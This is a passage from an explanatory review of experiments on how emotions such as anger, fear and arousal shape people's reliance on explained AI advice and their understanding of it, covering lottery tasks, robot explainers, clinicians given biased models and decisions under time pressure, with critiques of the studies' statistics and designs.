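Only six participants changed their decision after the explanation, and some of them moved in the opposite direction to what the researchers intended. The six were 26% of the total, which implies a sample of about 23 people. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 46%. When the researchers later tested an emotional explanation online, 61% of the people who had room to move towards Floka's advice did so. The two results are not strictly comparable, but the second is a reason not to conclude from the first that such messages generally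 fail.

It is also unclear what percentage would have counted as success. Some people change their minds when asked twice, with or without an explanation, and the experiment compared two emotions without comparing an explanation to no explanation. Even 26% may have been too many if most participants' first choices already suited them.

### Angry people told to stay neutral

In *Can AI Regulate Your Emotions?*, Lammert (2025) studied anger, which is common when technology doesn't work as people expect. She recruited participants online and randomly assigned them to six groups in a 2×3 design.

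| | Guided explanation | Emotional explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to stay neutral | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
| No instruction | Group 4 | Group 5 | Group 6 |

People in the top row first read an instruction to stay neutral and approach the experiment objectively and analytically. Everyone then went through a procedure designed to make them angry, and then did the lottery task with AI advice. Lammert measured reliance by the weight of advice and asked separately about trust.

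The instruction draws on research into *cognitive reappraisal*, which means changing how one thinks about a situation so that it provokes less emotion. In a 1998 experiment, James Gross showed people a film of an amputation. People asked to watch with detachment felt less disgust than those who simply watched, while people asked to hide their feelings felt about as much disgust as those who simply watched. Lammert gave the instruction before the provocation, which makes sense because anger is easier to prevent than to remove.

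According to Lammert's dissertation, angry people relied on the advice more when it came with a guided or an emotional explanation than when it came with none. They also relied on it more if they had read the instruction, and combining the instruction with an explanation appeared to raise reliance more than an explanation alone. The dissertation's opening synopsis gives only the direction of these differences, and its wording varies. In one passage the instruction "is associated with" greater reliance, and in another it can "significantly increase" people's willingness to follow the advice.

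Some of Lammert's colleagues have since summarised the experiment differently, writing that the instruction changed people's emotions but not their decisions. Lammert broadly agrees about emotion, saying her findings support earlier evidence that such instructions soften emotional reactions. But the accounts disagree about whether the instruction makes angry people follow advice more, so that claim should count as unconfirmed.

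Even if the claim is right, the instruction may not work by calming people. Telling them to be objective and analytical could make a computer's recommendation look like the objective choice, and they might then follow it because the experimenter seemed to want them to. Lammert could separate these explanations by giving the same instruction to people who weren't angry. If their reliance rose just as much, the effect would have little to do with anger.

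The reported pattern is also hard to reconcile with the group's earlier work. Thommes and colleagues found that a guided explanation raised reliance among aroused people and lowered it among calm ones. An instruction that made people calmer should therefore have weakened the benefit of the explanation, but Lammert describes the two as working better together. Either the instruction left people quite aroused, or it raised reliance in some other way, or arousal isn't what makes guided explanations persuasive.

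The most serious limitation is that Lammert made every participant angry. She varied the explanations and the instruction at random, so the experiment can show how these change the behaviour of angry people. Without a calm group for comparison, it can't show the effect of anger itself or test appraisal theory's prediction that angry people follow advice less. In the research group's first online experiment, a guided explanation raised the share of ordinary participants who took Floka's advice by about 11 percentage points, though the difference was borderline. If angry people respond to guided explanations in the same way, anger may have made no difference.

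Lammert suggests that instructions like hers could help professionals in disaster control, air traffic control and clinical care make more objective decisions. She also warns that overreliance in clinical care can lead to misdiagnosis. An instruction that increases reliance on both correct and incorrect advice could add to that risk. A doctor who is angry with a system because it has just been wrong twice has good reason to doubt its third recommendation, and telling the doctor to set that anger aside might also remove the doubt.

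### A U-shaped relation with arousal

Maurice Pape, Lammert and Kirsten Thommes (2026) studied arousal in general rather than one emotion. According to Paderborn University, their 73 participants imagined situations to put themselves into different emotional states, then worked on a task that was solvable for one group and unsolvable for the other. The researchers measured arousal through self-reports and heart rate. People with low or high arousal were more likely to follow AI recommendations than people with moderate arousal.

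A median split couldn't have revealed this pattern, because two averages can't show a curve. If people in the lowest, middle and highest thirds of arousal gave advice weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.50, the calmer half of the sample would average 0.43, because it contains the lowest third and half of the middle third. The more aroused half would also average 0.43, and a researcher comparing the halves would conclude that arousal has no effect.

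To find one, researchers need at least three levels of arousal or a model that allows a curve, such as

reliance = *a* + *b* × arousal + *c* × arousal²

where a positive *c* makes the line bend upwards. A positive *c* isn't enough, however. Reliance might fall steeply as arousal rises from low to moderate and then level off, and the formula would often fit this as a U. In 2018 the psychologist Uri Simonsohn proposed a stricter test, which fits one straight line to the lower part of the data and another to the upper part. A U-shape requires the first line to slope clearly down and the second clearly up. With 73 people, each line would rest on about 36, enough to detect reliably only a fairly strong correlation of around 0.45. A U-shape in a sample of this size is therefore a promising result that needs repeating.

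Although this was an experiment, its support for a causal claim is limited. Random assignment to a solvable or an unsolvable task creates two levels of frustration, but detecting a U-shaped effect requires at least three. The imagined situations may have added more variety, but people also react differently to the same puzzle, so temperament probably helped determine who ended up in the moderately aroused group. People who stay fairly composed when given an impossible task may also be more confident in their own answers. Researchers could test the causal claim by randomly assigning people to three inductions of increasing strength and checking that each one produced the intended level of arousal.

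### Whether the two findings on arousal can both hold

The 2024 result is easy to read as a linear effect of arousal. *Emotion-sensitive Explanation Model* (2025) summarizes it as showing that low arousal reduces people's need for an explanation, while high arousal makes them respond to explanations by taking more advice. Thommes and colleagues measured people's behavior, however, and not their need for explanations. The U-shaped result seems to contradict the linear reading, since it groups calm and highly aroused people together.

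But the two studies tested different things. Thommes and colleagues compared explanations within each half of their sample, whereas Pape and colleagues examined how arousal related to following advice. Both patterns can appear in the same data, as these invented weights of advice for three groups of equal size show.

| | Low arousal | Moderate arousal | High arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
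| Guided explanation | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

The bottom row is U-shaped. When the same people are split at the median level of arousal, the calm half relies less on advice with a guided explanation than without one (0.37 against 0.43), and the aroused half relies on it more (0.47 against 0.30), as Thommes and colleagues reported. The two ends of the U have different causes in this example, because calm people follow advice most when it has no explanation and aroused people follow it most when it has one.

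The labels may also refer to different levels of arousal in the two studies. The more aroused half of an online sample doing a quiet task might be only moderately aroused compared with people who have just struggled with an impossible puzzle. Researchers can't say where a particular user falls on the curve until they measure arousal on the same scale and vary the explanation at each level.

### Following less and judging better

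The researchers think moderately aroused people scrutinise AI recommendations more critically. Pape adds that the team is now studying whether people with low or high arousal are less interested in the explanations. Closer scrutiny at moderate arousal would fit the old claim that people perform best at that level, but the researchers observed that moderately aroused people followed advice less, which people can do without examining it.

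In an example with 40 decisions, the AI system is right 30 times. People with low or high arousal follow it 32 times, while moderately aroused people follow it only 24 times. The last two rows show two ways the moderately aroused group might reach that total.

| | Followed right advice (of 30) | Followed wrong advice (of 10) | Correct decisions (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low or high arousal | 24 | 8 | 26 |
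| Moderate arousal, checking the advice | 22 | 2 | 30 |
| Moderate arousal, simply more stubborn | 18 | 6 | 22 |

Moderately aroused people do better than everyone else if they check the advice, but worse if they are only more attached to their own answers. A study that counts how often people follow advice finds 24 in both cases. To support the claim about scrutiny, researchers would need to plant errors in the advice and show that moderately aroused people catch more of them without rejecting more of the correct advice. Time spent reading the explanation, or memory of its reasons, would be supporting evidence.

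Paderborn University's *Paper accepted at the World Conference on eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* suggests that the results could help to find a good level of arousal for working with explainable AI. This is premature, because a level at which people reject more advice is good for them only if the advice they reject is bad. If moderate arousal makes people stubborn, steering users towards it would make their decisions worse.

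### X-ray screeners and drivers

Other researchers have induced emotions before people used automated systems, though they mainly studied trust rather than explanations. In *Affective Processes in Human–Automation Interactions* (2011), Merritt used video clips to put people in a good or bad mood, then had them screen X-ray images with help from a fictitious automated aid. Happy participants trusted and liked the aid more throughout the task. Liking the aid predicted reliance on it early on, before participants had much experience of how well it worked. A cheerful user might therefore follow a new system for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

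A more recent experiment gives less support to this idea. Shirase (2026), in *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation*, a dissertation that Merritt supervised, tried to induce happiness, interest, anger, sadness and fear before a similar X-ray task. Shirase also looked at how well people's trust and reliance withstood the aid's errors. The procedure produced some of the emotions, but they had no significant relationship with trust or reliance. People's general tendency to trust machines predicted their initial trust much better. The results don't rule out a small effect, particularly for emotions that people barely felt. But they are a reason not to assume that the large effects of anger and gratitude on how people use human advice will carry over to machines.

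X-ray screening would suit research on appropriate reliance far better than the lottery, because a screener can be right or wrong. Researchers could give frightened and calm people the same correct and incorrect AI verdicts, with and without an outline around the suspicious object, and count the errors each group catches. An outline would also be easy to check, like the route through the maze.

*Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents* varied both people's emotions and the accuracy of the information they received. In this 2023 experiment, 48 students wrote for twelve minutes about a happy experience, an angry one or the previous day's schedule. They then sat in a simulator of a mostly self-driving car, next to a small humanoid robot that told them about events on the road and sometimes asked them to take over. Each student drove once with a robot that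 was always right and once with one that gave wrong information a third of the time. Students could decline to take over, so the researchers could measure compliance as well as trust.

The main finding was that happy students with the reliable robot reported more *affective trust*, which rests on an emotional bond, than the other students did with the unreliable one. They also took over the car more smoothly. The researchers conclude that such a bond needs both a happy driver and a reliable robot. *Cognitive trust*, which rests on evidence of ability, did not differ significantly.

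This experiment comes closer than the lottery experiments to testing whether people can tell good advice from bad, but it isn't a full test. Each emotion group had only 16 students, and each student could comply or refuse only three times per robot. Even when a message had one wrong detail, the driver might still have been right to take over. Testing whether anger helps people catch bad advice would have required some requests that drivers should refuse.

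Most of the evidence on induced emotion combined with explained AI advice comes from *Project A03* of TRR 318, a research centre at Paderborn and Bielefeld. Its publications include the 2023 experiments, both lottery papers from 2024 and Lammert's anger experiment, and the 2026 study comes from the same project. The studies share authors, and most use the same lottery and the same few explanations. If the questionnaire behind Floka's recommendations produces poor advice, the problem affects more than one of these experiments, and repeating the design won't reveal it.

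A follow-on project at Paderborn University, planned to run until June 2029, will study arousal that comes from the task, the surroundings or the explanation itself. Arousal caused by the explanation has been studied least in these experiments, which induced emotions before showing people the explanation. The man in the clinic, for example, was already frightened when he sat down, but he became more frightened when he read the words "ragged edge".

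## What emotional reactions do to the understanding of an explanation

The man in the clinic could not repeat the reasons for his biopsy, but he may still have understood them. If his doctor had asked whether a ragged edge makes cancer more or less likely, he could probably have answered. He might also understand every reason and still put off the biopsy because he dreads the needle.

*Recall* means being able to name the reasons afterwards, *understanding* means knowing how each reason bears on the advice, and *acting on* an explanation means letting it change the decision. Understanding matters most for catching bad advice. For example, a patient can use the false smoking history against the recommendation only if they realise that it counted in favour of the biopsy.

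### Ten reasons from a robot

In *Influence of prior and task-generated emotions on XAI explanation retention and understanding* (2025), Richter, Schütze and colleagues tested how well participants remembered and understood an explanation. They kept the lottery task and the five-minute recall, randomly assigning participants to remember either a frightening event or a happy one. After making its suggestion, a robot head called Flobi went through each participant's roughly ten questionnaire answers one at a time, with sentences such as "Because your political orientation is rather left, you are presumably less risk-friendly." An arrow on the screen showed the direction of each effect.

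The study ended with tests of recall and understanding. In the recall test, participants named aloud the features they remembered. In the understanding test, they saw each feature again and moved it to one side or the other to show whether it had lowered or raised Flobi's estimate of their willingness to take risks.

During the explanation, a camera filmed their faces and a program called EmoNet estimated their arousal in each frame. The researchers compared each estimate with those in a moving window of half a second:

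z = (current arousal − average in the window) / standard deviation in the window

A value above 2.5 counted as an emotional reaction to the feature that Flobi was explaining.

The test of understanding is fairly easy because there are only two directions to choose from, so a guess is right half the time. Someone who assumes that women take fewer risks than men could also get the direction for gender right without listening to the explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a harder test, in which 200 people learned how an AI system classified cases and then predicted its decisions from the explanations alone. Their ratings of their own understanding tracked their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, so asking a frightened patient whether he has understood is a poor substitute for testing him.

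### Lower understanding after a reaction

The preprint of the experiment, *Influence of prior and task generated emotions on XAI explanation retention*, covers 24 students, and the published version covers 43 people. The larger sample probably includes the smaller one, since both versions have the same programming error and show the same graph for "participant 25". The published version therefore isn't an independent replication.

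| | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 15 fear, 9 happiness | 20 fear, 23 happiness |
| Induced emotion and recall | No clear effect (p = .691) | No clear effect (p = .749) |
| Induced emotion and understanding | Marginal (p = .074) | No clear effect (p = .171) |
| Reactions during the explanation and recall | No clear effect | Marginal, fewer features recalled (p = .090) |
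| Reactions during the explanation and understanding | Lower (β = −0.45, p = .015) | Lower (β = −0.31, p = .022) |

The evidence for a marginal effect of induced emotion on understanding was weak even before the sample grew. The test behind it treated 240 answers as independent, although they came from 24 people who each received one emotion induction. A second model in the preprint, which accounted for differences between people, gave p = .108.

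Richter and colleagues' induction hardly frightened anyone, so the absence of a clear effect doesn't show that fear is harmless. In the published version, the fear group's median rating of its own arousal was 2 on a scale from 1 (calm) to 5 (aroused), and the happy group's was 1, so the study compared very calm people with slightly less calm ones. Both groups rated the pleasantness of their feelings at 2 out of 5.

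The main finding concerns the reactions that occurred during the explanation. The coefficient β comes from a logistic model, in which each reaction multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^β. In the preprint this is e^−0.45, or about 0.64. The model's intercept of 1.07 gives the starting point, which is a typical participant in one of the two emotion groups, answering about the feature that the model uses as its baseline:

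probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(1.07 − 0.45 × number of reactions))

The published coefficient is about a third smaller and multiplies the odds by 0.73. The last column below shows its effect from the same starting point.

| Reactions during the explanation | Correct, preprint | Correct, with the published coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 74% |
| One | 65% | 68% |
| Two | 54% | 61% |

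The preprint's model predicts that people who have two emotional reactions do only slightly better than guessing. But the published estimate is so uncertain that each reaction could cut the odds of a correct answer nearly in half or barely change them.

The results for recall were different. In the preprint, recall depended heavily on the feature, and a typical participant had about a 5% chance of naming the baseline feature aloud but a 54% chance of naming gender. In the published version, people named 30% of the features whose explanations had set off no reaction. At that rate, even a calm user who is given ten reasons may be able to name only three, which is how many the guided explanation gave in the earlier lottery experiments. Those three may not include the most important ones.

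### What the camera may have recorded

The formula for reactions detects sudden changes in arousal and can miss a high level of arousal. Suppose a calm person's estimates average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.01. A rise to 0.13 gives a z of 3 and counts as a reaction. If a terrified person's estimates average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10, a rise to 0.80 gives a z of only 2 and doesn't count. The formula might therefore count no reactions in someone who stayed terrified throughout.

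Facial movements unrelated to emotion could also cross the threshold. Several participants spoke up when they thought Flobi had made a mistake, and talking moves the mouth. When Flobi explained the role of life satisfaction, the program detected reactions in about 60% of the happy group and 30% of the fear group, although the fear group had rated themselves as more aroused. A chest strap recorded participants' heartbeats, but the researchers defined reactions from the face alone.

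*Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026) gives similar grounds for caution. It reports that software classified users' neutral or serious faces as negative when the users were calm and satisfied. That error concerns valence, but a program that estimates arousal has the same difficulty inferring a feeling from a face that shows little.

Even with a perfect detector, the result would only be a correlation between arousal and poorer understanding. Bielefeld University's *Paper accepted at MAI-XAI* summarises the finding as arousal impairing understanding, and *Emotion-sensitive Explanation Model* bases a design for adaptive systems on it. But confusion can also cause arousal. A participant who can't see what her even temper has to do with gambling may frown, trigger the detector, and later give a wrong answer because she didn't understand the reason.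 In *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025), users described how they felt when they needed software to explain something, and 143 of their responses reported negative emotions, including helplessness and fear of doing something wrong.

Disagreement could produce the same pattern. Someone told that his low life satisfaction makes him cautious may resent the claim and, at the end of the session, give his own view of himself instead of Flobi's. The test would score this as a failure to understand.

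The statistical model adjusts for the feature, so features that are both upsetting and hard to follow can't explain the whole result. But it doesn't fully separate differences between participants from the effects of individual reactions. If some participants found the whole session confusing and frowned throughout, they would have many reactions and low scores even if no reaction affected any answer. Researchers could test whether the reactions cause poorer understanding by showing an upsetting picture just before five of the ten reasons, chosen at random for each person, and seeing whether people understood those five worse.

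### The reason that Flobi got wrong

Because of a programming error, Flobi gave most participants the wrong explanation for one feature, their attitude towards the future. In the preprint, 80% of the fear group later agreed with Flobi about this feature, compared with 44% of the happy group. The researchers had expected frightened people to be more suspicious. They suggested that the cause was an emotional form of *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes or feels. On this account, frightened people assume that uncertainty about the future makes a person cautious, so the wrong explanation seems right to them.

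Of the frightened students, 12 of 15 agreed with Flobi, compared with 4 of 9 happy ones. If two more happy students had agreed, their figure would have been 67%. The true rate could plausibly lie between 55% and 93% for frightened people and between 19% and 73% for happy ones, and a standard exact test gives a p-value of about 0.10. The published version has a larger sample and reports 80% and 57%, for which the same test gives about 0.12. If that sample includes the first 24 students, then 4 of the 5 frightened people added later agreed with Flobi, as did 9 of the 14 happy ones, a much narrower gap (80% and 64%).

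The researchers also singled out this feature from ten after the fact, understandably, because Flobi had explained it wrongly. Tests in the preprint (p = .111) and the published version (p = .507) showed no clear evidence that emotion affected some features more than others.

Participants were asked how the feature had affected Flobi's estimate, not what they themselves believed about the feature, so a bigger sample wouldn't settle the matter. Flobi had told them the wrong direction, so repeating it was arguably the right answer, and the frightened group may just have remembered the explanation better. To show a confirmation bias, researchers would have to first record what people believe about each feature, then give them some reasons that fit those beliefs and others that contradict them, and ask which reasons they accept.

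The published version also reports that the fear group understood less than the happy group about the features that participants thought Flobi had got wrong, whether or not it had (p = .040). Richter and colleagues suggest that noticing an error pushed people who were already aroused past the point where they could think clearly. However, the test treats 160 answers as independent even though many came from the same people. It also compares only the features that people noticed, and fear may change what people notice, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the two groups are alike. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the 80% figure, which showed the fear group matching Flobi's explanation more often on the one feature that Flobi explained wrongly to most people.

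Errors in the reporting are a further reason for caution. The preprint gives a p-value of 1.22, but no probability can exceed 1, and the accompanying statistics imply .122. It also describes an effect as negative but prints it as 2.31, presumably without its minus sign, and it cites a speech-analysis program instead of the face-analysis program of the same name. The published version corrects these mistakes but has others. For example, life satisfaction and an even temper predicted recall according to its discussion, but its results list gender, health, political orientation and worries about money. These errors don't change the main coefficient, but someone should rerun the analysis from the raw data before a designer relies on the result.

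### Faces in a navigation game

An earlier study, *Toward Affective XAI* (Guerdan, Raymond and Gunes, 2021), connects facial expressions with performance. It analysed videos of people steering across a grid while trying to avoid computer-controlled agents. Each collision used five units of fuel, and each move or pause used one. Each person played at one of three difficulty levels, once with explanations of the agents' behaviour and once without. In the original experiment, explanations had reduced collisions at the hard level and increased them at the easy level, where people may not have needed them.

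The researchers predicted that explanations would make players look happier at the hard level and unhappier at the easy one. In support of the first prediction, they report that players at the hard level frowned less, raised their inner brows less and looked calmer when they had explanations. The second prediction failed. Richter and colleagues nevertheless describe it as established that explanations of an easy task cause negative feelings, and they name no source.

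The evidence for even the supported prediction is weak. Only 25 videos were usable, and seven of them came from the hard level. The researchers tested 11 facial measures at three levels. Two of those 33 tests reached significance, and chance alone would produce one or two. The programs' results also disagreed. Two programs scored 0.01 for agreement on whether a player had raised the inner brows, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

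Arousal rose both after collisions and just before players reached the goal, so an adaptive system that recorded only arousal couldn't distinguish a user who was failing from one who was about to succeed. Players frowned more when they felt more challenged and less when they agreed with the agents' decisions. They raised their inner brows more when they said they had paid close attention to the explanations. A designer who treated all eyebrow movement as distress might therefore remove explanations from the users paying the most attention to them. Guerdan and colleagues did not test whether anyone understood the explanations.

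### Interest, fear and the tone of an explanation

Asking people how an explanation makes them feel avoids the problems of inferring emotions from facial expressions. Bernardo and Seva (2023), in *Affective Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in the Development of Trust*, had 143 people identify animals and plants in 25 photographs with help from an AI system that explained its suggestions. After each photograph, participants rated their trust in the system and four groups of feelings.

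| Feelings about the explanation | Link with trust | Link with reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Interested surprise (interested, excited, amazed) | 0.229 | 0.115 |
| Trusting (happy, confident, trusting) | 0.192 | Not significant |
| Fearful dismay (afraid, angry, sad) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Anxious suspicion (suspicious, confused, nervous) | Not significant | Not significant |

The link between trusting feelings and trust is nearly circular, because participants in effect rated the same thing twice. The category of fearful dismay combines fear and anger, and their effects on reliance could cancel out. The link between interest and reliance is more informative, but it is small, and participants may have felt interested because they already found the system useful.

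Bernardo and Seva measured reliance crudely, counting participants as relying on the AI if they accepted more than half of its suggestions, so accepting 13 of 25 scored the same as accepting all 25. They also did not separate correct suggestions from incorrect ones. The numbers in *Affective Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in the Development of Trust* need checking too, because some percentages in the full paper fit a sample of 143 and others fit only 123. The abstract on the publisher's page gives 123 participants and reports that trusting feelings did go with high reliance.

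For a second experiment, reported in *Affective design analysis of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Bernardo and Seva (2023) varied the explanations themselves and collected data from 202 people. Examples evoked more interest and trusting feelings than lists of features did. A robotic style evoked much more fear and suspicion than a human one, and extra information reduced fear. This time, fear was associated with lower trust. The man in the clinic might therefore find the same list less frightening if it had kinder wording and a few similar cases beside it, but being calmer wouldn't necessarily help him spot a mistake.

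The experimenters also varied how often the AI was right. According to the tables in *Affective Design Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, trusting feelings were more strongly linked to trust when the AI was right 70% of the time (0.223) than when it was right 90% of the time (0.064). Fearful feelings lowered trust in the more accurate AI but had no clear effect on trust in the less accurate one. If behaviour followed the same pattern, pleasant explanations would increase reliance more when the AI was less accurate, and frightening ones would reduce reliance on the more accurate AI.

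### The missing link to accuracy

No published experiment appears to measure emotion, understanding and the accuracy of decisions in the same people. Richter and colleagues come closest on understanding. They also recorded participants' choices before and after Flobi's explanation, but they don't report whether people who understood less followed the advice more. Those choices can't be scored for accuracy because the lottery has no right answer. The navigation game has a clear measure of performance but no test of understanding.

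This gap matters because lower understanding may have little effect on decisions. Suppose an AI system gives 100 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and a user catches a wrong one whenever she understands the false reason behind it. By the preprint's figures, she would catch about 15 of the 20 if she had no emotional reactions and about 13 if she had one during each explanation, a difference of two errors in 100 decisions. The difference would be smaller if she rarely checked the reasons, and larger if the reasons that upset people most were also the most likely to be false.

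The hotel-review task would suit an experiment on this because each review is either genuine or fake. Researchers could frighten half the participants and show everyone AI verdicts, some of them wrong, with the words behind each verdict highlighted. After each decision, they could ask participants which way two of the highlighted words had pushed the AI. If frightened people understood less and accepted more wrong verdicts, researchers would next check whether the same people did both. The questions could themselves change the result, since people who expect a test read more carefully, so another group would have to make the decisions without being asked the questions.

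## Decisions under real pressure: clinicians, time limits and distressed users

The lottery experiments had no right answers and only a few euros at stake. A doctor's diagnosis can be right or wrong, and the doctor may have to make it quickly for a patient who might die. Researchers have given doctors deliberately wrong AI advice and tested how people use AI advice under time limits, but they have mostly not recorded what the participants felt.

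### Clinicians given wrong advice

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from being misled by a biased AI model. They gave 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The clinicians judged two patients without AI, then six with an AI model's ratings. For three of those six, the researchers used a deliberately biased model. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray behind each rating.

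| Advice | Accuracy without heatmap | Accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and adding the heatmap restored about two of them. The margin of error runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The heatmaps may have had no effect, or may have reversed up to two-thirds of the loss, but they clearly didn't reverse all of it.

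An example in Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* suggests why. One model rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Recognizing this bias from a heatmap is much harder than spotting a false smoking history, because a clinician has to notice that the highlighted area is bone, remember that pneumonia affects the lungs, and work out that the model is responding to the patient's age.

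Wrong AI advice can make even very experienced clinicians much less accurate, though experience offers some protection. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

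In other experiments with clinicians, explanations also added little to accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and heatmap-style explanations, though the last increase could be due to chance. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI support raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations raised their trust and confidence but brought no significant further gain in accuracy.

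Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Those who read step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those working alone and 7.2 points higher than those who got a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, gave no clear benefit.

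Step-by-step reasoning from the model probably helped radiologists, but mainly by making them readier to accept correct diagnoses. The researchers conclude that it helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors, but their own figures on wrong diagnoses don't support this. Radiologists who read the reasoning gave the model's wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time, about the same as those given little or no explanation (25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the accompanying text was correct). The step-by-step output was also right slightly more often (in 80% of cases against 75%), but an analysis that adjusted for this still favoured step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the ranked list gave the model's wrong first choice at least 63% of the time. Doctors use such lists to keep their minds open, so a familiar format does not necessarily prevent overreliance.

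Training in AI may not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that compared doctors exposed to erroneous recommendations from a language model with doctors given error-free ones. AI-Rx, a physician's newsletter, reports what appear to be this trial's results, with 84.9% accuracy among doctors given error-free recommendations and about 14 percentage points less among the others. The newsletter attributes the drop to AI exposure, but if both groups had AI advice, the errors in that advice caused it.

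None of these results is direct evidence about emotion. A clinician reading about a patient on a screen can't harm anyone, and may feel nothing stronger than a wish to do well. We can infer that expertise doesn't reliably protect people from wrong advice, but not whether fear makes them more vulnerable to it.

### Ten seconds to judge a slide

Many hospital decisions are hurried, and a countdown on a screen imitates this cheaply. It may raise arousal, but it doesn't measure it.

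In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Each person judged 20 images without AI, then the same images two weeks later with an AI system's estimate. In each round, half the images had a ten-second limit, shown as a countdown.

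Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers scored an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. Participants made 560 estimates with AI. The AI's advice moved 29 of these from the wrong side of the threshold to the right side, and 38 from the right side to the wrong side. Overall, these switches made decisions about which samples qualify for sequencing slightly worse, even though the AI reduced the average error in percentage points. A hospital that looked only at average error would therefore consider the AI a success.

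The 38 harmful switches are 7% of all 560 estimates. That total includes estimates where the AI was right and estimates where the person was wrong from the start, so 7% is not an overreliance rate in the sense used earlier. The share of correct answers that people gave up when the AI contradicted them must be higher.

Harmful switches were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 out of 280 in each condition. The errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without it, and Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the countdown made overreliance more severe. But with only 19 cases in each condition and errors that varied widely, the difference could easily be due to chance.

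The countdown also raised a reliance score, from 0.49 to 0.55, and this difference was statistically significant. The score is

|final answer − first answer| / (|final answer − advice| + |final answer − first answer|)

People who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, will give somewhat different answers even without advice. Someone who says 30% and later 34%, with an AI estimate of 50%, gets a reliance score of 4 / (16 + 4) = 0.2 even if they ignored the AI. Ten-second estimates are probably less consistent than careful ones, so the score could rise under time pressure without anyone relying more on the AI. A group that judged the images twice with no AI would have shown how much of the score came from inconsistency.

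*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same experiment, found that participants with more professional experience or more confidence in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI's advice. This fits the idea that anxious people take more advice because they doubt themselves, but the researchers measured confidence, not anxiety, and didn't vary either.

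### Whichever answer came first

The effect of time pressure seems to depend on whether people see the advice before or after making up their own minds. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), online volunteers played doctors prescribing medicine to sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and a set of rules for working out the best medicine. An AI system recommended a medicine and named an intermediate symptom that led to it, which participants could check against the rules. It recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

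The researchers used two clocks to create time pressure, one for the whole session and one showing a suggested minute per alien. The second clock turned orange, then red, then counted into negative numbers, but never forced an answer. In the main experiment, 316 people worked either with or without the clocks. In the table, a second-best medicine counts as half right, and "copying" means giving the AI's answer when it was wrong or second-best.

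| | No clocks | Clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no AI | 66% | 51% |
| Accuracy when advice came first | 77% | 74% |
| Accuracy when people answered before seeing advice | 79% | 76% |
| Copying when advice came first | 41% | 59% |
| Copying when people answered before seeing advice | 36% | 44% |

Time limits clearly made people copy the AI's advice more when they saw it before answering. The increase was smaller when people had already answered, although the difference between the two increases is within the margin of error. The extra copying did little harm here because the AI was usually right. Time limits lowered accuracy by 15 points for people without AI and by only three for people with it.

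In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had the same 159 people work with and without the clocks, and found no clear increase in copying of the AI's advice with them. Participants kept hurrying after the clocks were turned off. If hospital staff do the same, they may keep rushing after a busy period has ended.

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), participants answered spatial and counting problems alone, then saw an AI system's suggestion and gave a final answer. When they had less time for the final answer, they followed the AI less and kept their own answers more often. The effects of shortening the time for the first answer depended on the task.

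These results fit together if hurried people stay close to whichever answer they already have in mind, copying the AI's answer when they see it first and keeping their own when they have just worked it out. The pathologists also fit this explanation, since their own estimates were two weeks old and the AI's estimate was on the screen. However, the explanation rests on comparisons between quite different tasks, and testing it would require an experiment that varies both the order of the answers and the deadline.

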